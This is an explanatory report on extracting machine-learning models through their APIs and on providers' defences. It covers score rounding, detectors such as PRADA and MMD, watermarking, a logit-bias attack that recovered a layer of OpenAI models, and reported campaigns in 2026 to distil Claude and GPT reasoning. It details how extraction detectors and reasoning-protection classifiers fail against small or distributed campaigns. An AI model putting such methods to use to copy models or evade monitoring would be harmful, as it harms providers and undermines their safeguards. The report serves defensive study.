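Contracts bind only the people who accept them, and query fees do little to deter a small extraction. A provider that wants more protection has to change the service itself. It can return less information with each answer, monitor traffic for signs of extraction, or prepare evidence that would later identify a copy. All of these measures also affect honest customers, who send nearly all the queries.

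Providers usually don't learn that a defence has failed, because people who copy a model have no reason to report it. A provider can test a defence by copying its own model twice, once from answers given with the defence on and once from answers given with it off. It uses the same inputs and query budget for both copies, then compares their fidelity.

### Rounding scores and returning only labels

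The easiest change is to make the scores coarser. In their study of emotion and sentiment services, Liang and colleagues imitated Google's likelihood bands on answers from Amazon and Face++ by dividing the confidence scale into intervals and replacing each score with the midpoint of its interval. Any score from 0.5 up to 0.7, for example, became 0.6. The table shows the change in the copies' fidelity, in percentage points, on four collections of faces.

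| Service | KDEF | RAF-DB | ExpW | FER+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −1.54 | −2.76 | −1.98 | −0.45 | −1.68 |
| Face++ | +0.43 | −0.76 | +0.31 | −0.98 | −0.25 |

Rounding reduced fidelity to Amazon on every collection, but its effect on fidelity to Face++ was inconsistent. Liang and colleagues conclude that rounding isn't a sufficient defence.

Even the largest loss from rounding, 2.76 points on RAF-DB, is cheap to make up. With exact scores, a copy of Amazon's model reached 61.08% fidelity after 6,144 queries and 63.53% after about 12,200. Subtracting 2.76 points from the second figure leaves 60.77%, so rounding lowered fidelity about as much as halving the number of queries. At Amazon's current price, the extra 6,000 or so queries cost about $6.

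Google's real bands may protect somewhat more than this, because they are words and an extractor has to guess which numbers they stand for.

A provider could go further and return only the label, but an extractor can still train a copy this way because training combines many labels. Suppose an extractor sends 100 photographs of faces with expressions between a smile and surprise, and the service labels 80 "happiness" and 20 "surprise". No single label shows how close the decision was, but a copy trained on all 100 learns which features go with each label and roughly where the boundary between the two classes lies.

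*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) compared copies of handwritten-digit and traffic-sign models trained on labels alone with copies trained on full probabilities. The probabilities hardly improved a copy's agreement with its target, but they did improve the attacker's chances of making adversarial examples that also fooled the target. Krishna and colleagues found a similarly small difference in agreement for copies of a sentiment model. Withholding probabilities therefore protects a service more against adversarial examples than against a competitor copying it to replace it.

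Small models are an exception. Tramèr and colleagues needed about twenty times as many queries to copy logistic regressions from labels alone, but the queries still cost very little.

Theoretical work suggests that a complete defence is unlikely. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites work by Chandrasekaran and others arguing that a reasonably accurate model always leaks information that could lead to extraction, even if it returns only labels and adds randomness to them.

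Withholding confidence scores also affects honest customers who use them. An insurer, for example, might accept a damage label automatically when its score is above 0.95 and send the other photographs to an assessor. Without scores, the insurer would have to check every photograph or accept every label. A reasonable compromise is to leave scores out by default, return them on request, and round them to the precision that customers need.

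### Returning false scores or false labels

Some defences change the scores but keep the top label. If the model scores a face at 0.82 for happiness, 0.14 for surprise and 0.005 for disgust, the API might swap the last two scores before returning them. This doesn't affect customers who use only the label, but a copy trained on the scores learns to associate smiles with disgust.

Returning false scores with the correct label can't protect a model better than returning the label alone, because an attacker can still use the label. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* makes the same point about a defence of this kind by Lee and others. For customers, false scores can be worse than none, since the insurer's 0.95 would no longer show the model's actual confidence.

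If the service already returns only labels, the remaining option is to make some of them wrong. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this by randomly changing 10% of the predictions from models that classify the points of a network, such as users linked by friendships. The study's own extraction method still did better than the others it tested. The same defence would lower the accuracy of a service that is right 92% of the time to about 83%. Every honest customer would get these less accurate answers, while a copy trained on many answers can tolerate some scattered mistakes, as the translation and sentiment copies did.

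Adaptive misinformation is more selective. When the model's highest score is low, it treats the input as unfamiliar and mixes in the output of a second model trained to avoid the correct class. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that a classifier's accuracy fell from 91.56% without the defence to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at increasingly strict settings. The strictest setting adds about 64,000 wrong answers per million queries, mainly for customers with unusual inputs, such as a rare flower or a badly lit photograph.

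The defence also depends on extractors sending unfamiliar inputs. In the studies of live image services, ordinary photographs were enough to make a useful copy, and the defence is least likely to affect those inputs.

A language model provider can rewrite the model's output to make it less useful for training a copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on a 72-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 queries for each copy. One method weakened the copies made by one extraction technique but had little effect on those made by two others. The most consistent method had only a modest effect.

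Customers are likely to notice the errors that all these defences introduce before the provider learns whether it has stopped anyone from copying the model. Zhao and colleagues consider security and accuracy hardest to balance in high-stakes applications, which need both. A provider of medical or identity checks has a strong reason not to falsify answers at all.

### PRADA and unnatural queries

Detection defences examine the queries and do not change the answers. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distances between one account's queries. Many early extraction methods started with a small set of real images and made the rest by changing the pixel values of earlier ones by a fixed amount. The distances between such images cluster around a few values, while the distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve.

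PRADA works in three steps:

1. For each new query, it finds the nearest stored query from the same account that received the same label, and records the distance.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and measures how closely the rest fit a bell curve. The measure, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, is close to 1 for a good fit.
3. If the statistic falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

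On handwritten digits, PRADA detected all three attacks tested and raised no false alarms. It detected two within 130 queries, soon after they switched from 100 real images to artificial ones, and the third after 5,560 queries.

Attacks on a traffic-sign model were harder to detect without false alarms. At a threshold with no false alarms, PRADA missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught all four but caused many false alarms in a simulation of a car photographing the same sign 30 times as it approached. Juuti and colleagues exclude that simulation from the 0.1% false-alarm rate they give for the higher threshold. They accept that PRADA may not suit every service.

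A more basic weakness is that PRADA assumes extractors have few real inputs. Someone who queries a face service with a public collection of photographs sends much the same images as an honest customer, so the distances between queries look ordinary too. PRADA may still be useful for a custom model whose inputs are hard to find, because an extractor is then more likely to need artificial ones.

PRADA also transfers badly to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied it to language queries, where it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, performing about as well as flagging accounts at random.

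### Comparing traffic with past traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* proposes a different test for language-model traffic. Instead of judging single queries, it asks whether a batch of 1,500 has an unusual mix of subjects and styles. A sentence encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, first converts each query. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in squared form is

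MMD² = similarity within the new batch + similarity within past traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

Each term is an average over pairs of queries. If the new batch resembles past traffic, all three averages might be 0.30, and the result is 0. If the batch is concentrated on a few medical topics, the averages might be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, and the result is 0.30.

The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with one another 1,000 times and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below. The provider therefore needs no examples of extraction.

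The researchers tested 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches. Its success depended on how much of a batch came from an extractor:

| Extractor's share of the batch | 5% | 10% | 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches caught | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |

The detector needs large batches. In a separate test on five of the pairings, it caught 93.6% of batches with a 10% share when each batch held 1,500 queries, but only 4.8% when each held 100.

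The record of past traffic must also be free of extraction queries. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches, so a sudden rise in alarms can mean that the reference data is contaminated. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because it didn't increase false alarms, but it lowered the detection rate for batches with 5% extraction queries from 59.7% to 31.0%.

Real traffic is less orderly than the traffic in these tests. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on a public log of real chats, with simulated extraction campaigns added. Khilar set the threshold to produce false alarms in 1% of weeks, but they occurred in 11.6%, partly because users' interests change from week to week.

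Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose queries shift together. The detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks on 17 weeks of held-out chats, with false alarms in about 2%. But in these simulations, the accounts doing the extraction made up at least 14% of the population. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Small groups of accounts running an ordinary mathematics test also set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks, because it responds to any coordinated change of topic.

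Liu and colleagues found that the MMD test and another detector share PRADA's weakness with ordinary inputs. Both detected questions generated from templates, but could hardly tell questions taken from public collections apart from honest traffic.

### False alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when extraction is rare. Take an illustrative service with a million accounts, 100 of which are extracting its model. Suppose a detector catches 99% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

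- true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 102 is correct. If each takes 15 minutes to review, all of them together take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Running the detector repeatedly increases the chance of flagging an honest customer. If an honest account has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week and the errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²).

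The provider can reduce false alarms by checking only the accounts that send enough queries to train a useful copy. If there are 20,000 such accounts, including all 100 extractors, the same detector raises 199 false alarms and 99 true ones. About one alarm in three is then correct, and a small team could review all 298 alarms.

An alarm is therefore a reason to review an account or ask the customer about it, but poor grounds for suspension, even where the contract allows suspension on suspicion alone. Appeals also help show how often the detector flags customers wrongly. If most flagged customers turn out to have an ordinary explanation, the detector needs a stricter threshold or needs to be applied to a narrower group of accounts.

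### Marking text through word choice

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this through word choice. The service keeps a secret list of common adjectives and their synonyms, and a rule that always picks the same word from each group. For example, it might always replace "great" with "outstanding". Another version chooses between British and American spellings, word by word. A model trained on the service's answers learns the same word and spelling choices.

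To test a suspect model, the provider asks it for new text and counts the words that belong to the list. Suppose it finds n such words, of which k match the secret choices. If each word has M alternatives, the test assumes that an innocent model matches with probability 1/(M + 1). The p-value is the probability that an innocent model would produce a count at least this unusual:

p-value = 2 × the smaller of P(X ≥ k) and P(X ≤ k)

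where X is the number of matches expected from n independent random choices. With one alternative per word, 18 matches out of 20 give a p-value of about 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

He et al. trained copies on marked translations, summaries and image captions. When the mark secretly chose between two alternatives for each word, the translation copy used the chosen one 92% of the time (p < 10⁻⁸). The copy's BLEU score was 30.1, compared with 30.3 without the mark. The mark was still detectable when only 10% of the copy's training translations came from the marked service and people had written the rest.

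Average scores don't show some of the damage. One copy produced the phrase "there can be a outstanding deal of individual variability", because the mark had replaced "great" in "a great deal". Customers who publish the service's text would notice mistakes like that.

The p-value also depends on the assumption that an innocent model chooses at random. A model that always uses American spelling violates this assumption, and it will look like a copy if the secret list happens to assign American spellings to most of the common words. In He and colleagues' experiments, unmarked models matched the list about as often as chance predicted, but a provider should check this on many independent models before accusing anyone. The provider should also be able to show that it fixed the list before examining the suspect, since otherwise it could have chosen a list to fit the suspect's output.

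A low p-value doesn't show who sent the queries, because the suspect model's owner might have trained it on a published collection of the service's answers, such as HAPI or OCR-IDL.

A small extraction may not leave a usable mark in the copy. Liu and colleagues tested three other ways of marking a language model's text, and the marks didn't consistently survive in copies trained on 1,000 answers. The translation copy in the study by He and colleagues learned from about 4.5 million sentence pairs, which may explain much of the difference in results.

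A classifier has no synonyms to choose from, so the usual way to watermark it is to return wrong answers to a tiny, random share of queries and later check whether a suspect model repeats the mistakes. He et al. point out that the provider has to do this for every customer, because it doesn't know who is extracting, and then store and search all the altered answers. If it altered one answer in 1,000, a customer sending a million images a month would receive 1,000 deliberate errors each month.

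### CREDIT and what its proof covers

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, verify ownership by comparing what happens inside two models. Before giving its answer, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The provider adds random noise to its own model's embeddings. Later, it runs the same test inputs through its model and a suspect, and estimates their mutual information, meaning how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's. A result above a threshold τ counts as evidence of copying:

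β = nΔ² / (2σ²),  τ = β × [1 − ρ·e^(−Qβ / (ηdv))]

Here n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs, and σ is the amount of noise. Q is the extractor's query budget, d is the length of an embedding, v is the number of test inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. More noise lowers β, and a larger query budget brings τ closer to β.

Shen and colleagues prove that if a model's embeddings don't depend on the added noise, its mutual information with the protected model can't exceed β. They also prove that the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of test inputs grows. This second guarantee only limits the error in estimating the mutual information, so it applies to an innocent model only if its true value is below τ, and to a copy only if its true value is above τ. Experiments are needed to show whether real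 models meet these conditions.

In the experiments, CREDIT separated copies from independent models perfectly for four types of image classifier. Four older methods scored between 41% and 80% on the same measure, where 50% is chance. The number of models was probably small. All 16 of the older methods' scores are multiples of 1/162, which is what 81 pairs would give if ties count as half, and 81 pairs could mean nine copies and nine independent models. A method that correctly cleared all nine independent models could still wrongly flag more than a quarter of such models in wider use.

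The independent models may also have been easy to recognise as not stolen, because Shen and colleagues define them as models trained from scratch on unrelated data. A real dispute is more likely to involve a rival that honestly trained its own model for the same task, perhaps on some of the same public photographs. Two accurate models of the same ten classes share up to 3.3 bits of information because both embeddings reveal the class.

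Customers would lose little accuracy. The noise lowered it by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on two standard collections of photographs. The greater difficulty is getting access to a rival's embeddings, because its prediction API normally returns answers without them. The provider might have to wait for a lawsuit in which a court orders the rival to let an expert inspect the model.

Other methods leave the service unchanged and only query the suspect model. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, DuFFin, which compares the suspect model's answers to chosen questions with those of the provider's model. It did not consistently rank copied language models above unrelated ones, so a match would be weak evidence. A provider can check any detection method for failures in advance by running it on models it knows are not copies and on copies it has made itself.

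### Matching the defence to the service

The table applies these options to the three kinds of service. "Untested" means no published test appears to exist for that kind of service.

| Option | Image classifier | OCR | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or rounder scores | Suitable, weak protection | Suitable for word scores | Suitable for scores and alternative transcripts |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Rarely acceptable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
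| Traffic detection | Suitable with human review | Untested | Untested |
| Marked answers | Requires wrong labels | Unsuitable for the text | Spelling only, untested |
| CREDIT | Possible with access to the suspect | Untested | Untested |

For an image classifier, rounding scores and reviewing unusual high-volume accounts do the least harm. A provider with an especially valuable custom model might also use CREDIT and accept its small loss of accuracy. Deliberate errors make sense only where a wrong label does almost no harm, such as when suggesting tags for holiday photographs.

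An OCR service has much less room to change its answers, because customers pay for the exact text on the page. Changing "1058" to "1059" on an invoice could send a payment to the wrong account. At OCR-IDL's average page length, altering even one word in 1,000 would cause an error on about one page in 16. Using a synonym, such as "outstanding" for "great" in a contract, is just as wrong. The provider can leave out word scores unless customers ask for them, but an attacker can still train a copy on the text.

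Extraction is also difficult to detect in OCR services, because a law firm digitising its archive and an extractor collecting training data may both send a million ordinary pages. Checking the content would mean analysing, and perhaps storing, confidential documents. The provider may learn more from the account's history and a conversation with the customer than from the pages.

An OCR provider can instead keep a dated, private record of pages on which its service makes unusual mistakes, and check whether a suspected copy makes the same ones. This doesn't affect the service honest customers receive. DuFFin's poor results call for caution, though, and the provider would need to exclude mistakes that unrelated engines also make. Oliynyk and colleagues found research outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate extraction, so an OCR or speech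 provider has to do much of this testing itself.

Speech recognition gives providers slightly more freedom, because sound doesn't determine spelling. A secret pattern of spellings, such as "colour" in some places and "color" in others, wouldn't misreport what the speaker said. But a transcript that mixes "colour" with "center" looks careless, and many customers require one style throughout. Changing the words themselves is unacceptable in a medical note or a court record. A safer defence is to return one transcript by default and offer ranked alternatives only to customers who need them.

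## How providers have acted on extraction

Researchers have reported successful extractions to providers since 2016. In February of that year, Tramèr and colleagues notified the services they had studied, and Zhao and colleagues later notified Microsoft and Clarifai. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these disclosures changed the products. Amazon has since closed the platform from the 2016 study to new users, but that alone doesn't show that extraction was the reason.

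Several changes to image services make copying harder, although the providers gave other reasons for them. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition and began vetting face-recognition customers to prevent misuse, and Google describes its likelihood bands as a way to keep answers stable. AWS and Google address extraction more directly in their contracts, which now forbid it and restrict training models on the services' answers.

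Image, OCR and speech services may still have technical defences. Liang and colleagues found no clear sign of any in HAPI's archive, but stored answers can't show whether a provider monitors or suspends accounts. A provider that runs a detector also has good reason not to publish how it works.

Language-model companies have described their responses in some detail, and their models now also read images and documents.

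### A disclosure that changed two APIs

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API queries to recover the last layer's matrix for two OpenAI models and the width of five. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the list by the matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

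| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exact. The two matrices matched the real ones almost perfectly, apart from a linear transformation that queries can't determine.

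The layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method, it holds about 131 million numbers (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the total. They see no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one.

The leak depended on two optional features. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission before they extracted anything from its models. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and told every service they knew to be vulnerable. Google and OpenAI then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers' suggested defences included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens,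 and refusing requests that use both features. Refusing those requests, with no other change, would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

Google and OpenAI could fix this leak because it depended on particular API parameters, which a provider can restrict without changing ordinary answers. Restricting parameters does not prevent imitation, because the extractor trains on the answers themselves.

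The method also works only if a model has more possible outputs than its width. An emotion classifier with seven classes has far fewer, so its scores wouldn't reveal its width this way. The method could work on an image tagger with more than 10,000 labels if the tagger returned a precise score for every label, which is another reason to return only the top few.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

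In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three sought hard-to-build skills such as coding, reasoning and software tool use, and Moonshot's campaign also covered computer vision.

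The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of just under 700 each, which an ordinary customer could easily send. A provider that reviews only its busiest accounts to limit false alarms could therefore miss much of a campaign like this. The traffic wasn't evenly spread, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

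Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns the accounts shared. Similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, and some accounts used the same payment methods or synchronized their requests. Anthropic attributed the traffic to the three companies partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it traced other accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It has described this evidence but not published the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

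Anthropic responded by building detectors for suspicious prompts and coordinated accounts, and by sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types the fraudsters had exploited most. At the time, it was still developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

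OpenAI reported a narrower campaign on 30 September 2026. According to its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the campaign targeted protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. Customers normally see only the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. By 28 July there were 15,000 users, and OpenAI says it stopped the operation that day. It banned accounts, tightened sign-up checks, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that had exposed the reasoning. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

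OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson, of CyberScoop, notes that it offered no technical evidence. OpenAI told the publication that it was withholding further details for security reasons. An image or speech provider could be silent for the same reason.

### What the reported improvements measure

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published early evidence that its new defences were working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the data harvested by distillers fell by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as measuring this by "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers".

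The figure therefore measures how much of Claude's reasoning reached distillers. It would fall even if a distiller switched to collecting only final answers. It also depends on Anthropic recognising distillers, since a direct count would miss any campaign the company never noticed, before or after the change.

Cutting the data used to train a copy by 90% can lower its quality by much less than 90%. When Liang and colleagues copied Microsoft's emotion model, using less than a tenth of the photographs lowered fidelity by only seven points. A language model learning to write software may lose more or less than this, but its loss also may not be proportional to the cut in data.

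The fullest account of the defences is *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points. The summaries may still have taught the copy a great deal, but measuring how much would require its score before this training.

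Anthropic's controls work at three levels:

- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, which closes one route to the protected reasoning.
- A classifier blocks requests that try to draw the reasoning out.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

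The company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Anthropic acknowledges that honest customers bear some of the burden. Some developers had to update their software. The classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but at a rate just under that, a company sending a million ordinary requests could lose nearly 1,000 and still pay for them. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic.

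OpenAI tested how often attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeeded and published the results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Attempts to obtain reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-generated news brief, reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, measured with six attacking models.

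These are large improvements against the attacks OpenAI tested, but the tests can't show how well the newer model would withstand a method nobody has tried yet. The July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and companies that let a model act on its own may need to read them to notice when it stops following instructions. Without them, a bad process may run longer before anyone stops it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, suggests that fear of distillation also led Google to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, which customers had briefly been able to read.

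### The US advisory

The US government has taken up the companies' complaint. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum describing industrial-scale extraction campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly reached the models directly, through cloud providers and through resellers that hid who was sending the requests.

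The agencies recommend three immediate actions:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price.
- Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share intelligence between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

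Some details of the accusations are odd or inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run without an OpenAI account. These details are a reason to treat the lists with care, though they don't refute the broader charge.

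### Is distillation the reason for the accused companies' progress?

A 2026 paper from Fudan University in Shanghai responds that American companies are accusing China of theft for using a widely accepted industry technique. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate, but they object to the fraudulent accounts, broken terms of service and scale of the copying, so the paper leaves much of their complaint unanswered.

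Doubts about how much distillation contributes are harder to dismiss. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much it contributes before they restrict AI models. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Yet Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total it reported in February. That is a tiny amount of text compared with what developers use in a large model's initial training. The exchanges could matter much more in the later stages, when developers train a model on far smaller sets of worked examples. The figure also includes only what Anthropic noticed on its own service.

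CNAS disagrees, arguing that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is about to speed up AI research.

Traffic volumes can't establish how much of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's progress came from the collected answers. To find out, one would train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results. The tests comparing full with summarised reasoning come fairly close, but they used the American companies' own experimental models. They show that reasoning is valuable training data, but not how much it contributed to Moonshot's or DeepSeek's progress.

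### What carries over to short answers

The results that look most impressive, Anthropic's 90 to 99% and OpenAI's 0.2%, come from protecting something that customers don't need to receive. A conventional image, OCR or speech service has little like that to protect, because extractors train on the same labels or transcripts that customers pay for.

Confidence scores are the nearest equivalent to hidden reasoning, but withholding them does less to hinder copying. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, a copy of a sentiment model lost 0.7 points of fidelity when trained on labels alone, while Anthropic's copy lost 8.6 points on a coding test. The comparison is rough because the scales differ.

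Protecting the reasoning also does little to prevent extraction from a general model used for OCR, because a transcription is a final answer and the new controls leave final answers visible. Cardoso and colleagues trained DharmaOCR on transcriptions from Claude Sonnet 4 and two other general models.

Detectors that inspect the content of requests also depend on language. A prompt requesting a model's private reasoning reveals the sender's purpose, but a photograph of a face or a scan of an invoice looks the same whether the sender wants the output for business use or to train a model.

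Measures aimed at accounts carry over much better. Checks at sign-up, links between payment methods and warnings from other providers all work regardless of what an account sends. Any service can also detect a sudden jump to maximum usage, although a customer starting to digitise an archive would cause one too. Comparing a subscription's price with its usage doesn't help where customers pay for each query, because heavy use produces a larger bill. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so it can treat disguised traffic from there as suspicious from the start. AWS can't apply the same rule because it sells its services in China through a local company.

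Even good account monitoring is better at detecting large extraction campaigns than small ones. Anthropic could look for patterns across thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. The largest extraction in Liang and colleagues' study required about 12,200 photographs, a normal volume for a single customer.

Of the agencies' recommendations, altering answers for suspected distillers is the least suitable for these services. When extraction is rare, most flagged customers are honest. An honest customer may still find a slightly weaker essay useful, but not a wrong invoice number.

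The 2024 repair to the language-model APIs is easier to copy. A provider can list every optional field and parameter, check what each reveals alone and in combination, and restrict those that reveal more than customers use. This takes little effort and can be done before anyone attacks, but it only stops leaks through those fields and parameters.

Investigating accounts costs more, and a cheap service may not earn enough to justify it. At $100 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $25, more than the $11 to $17 that Amazon or Google would charge for those 12,200 photographs. Such a review is easier to justify for a valuable custom model or for jobs of millions of pages.
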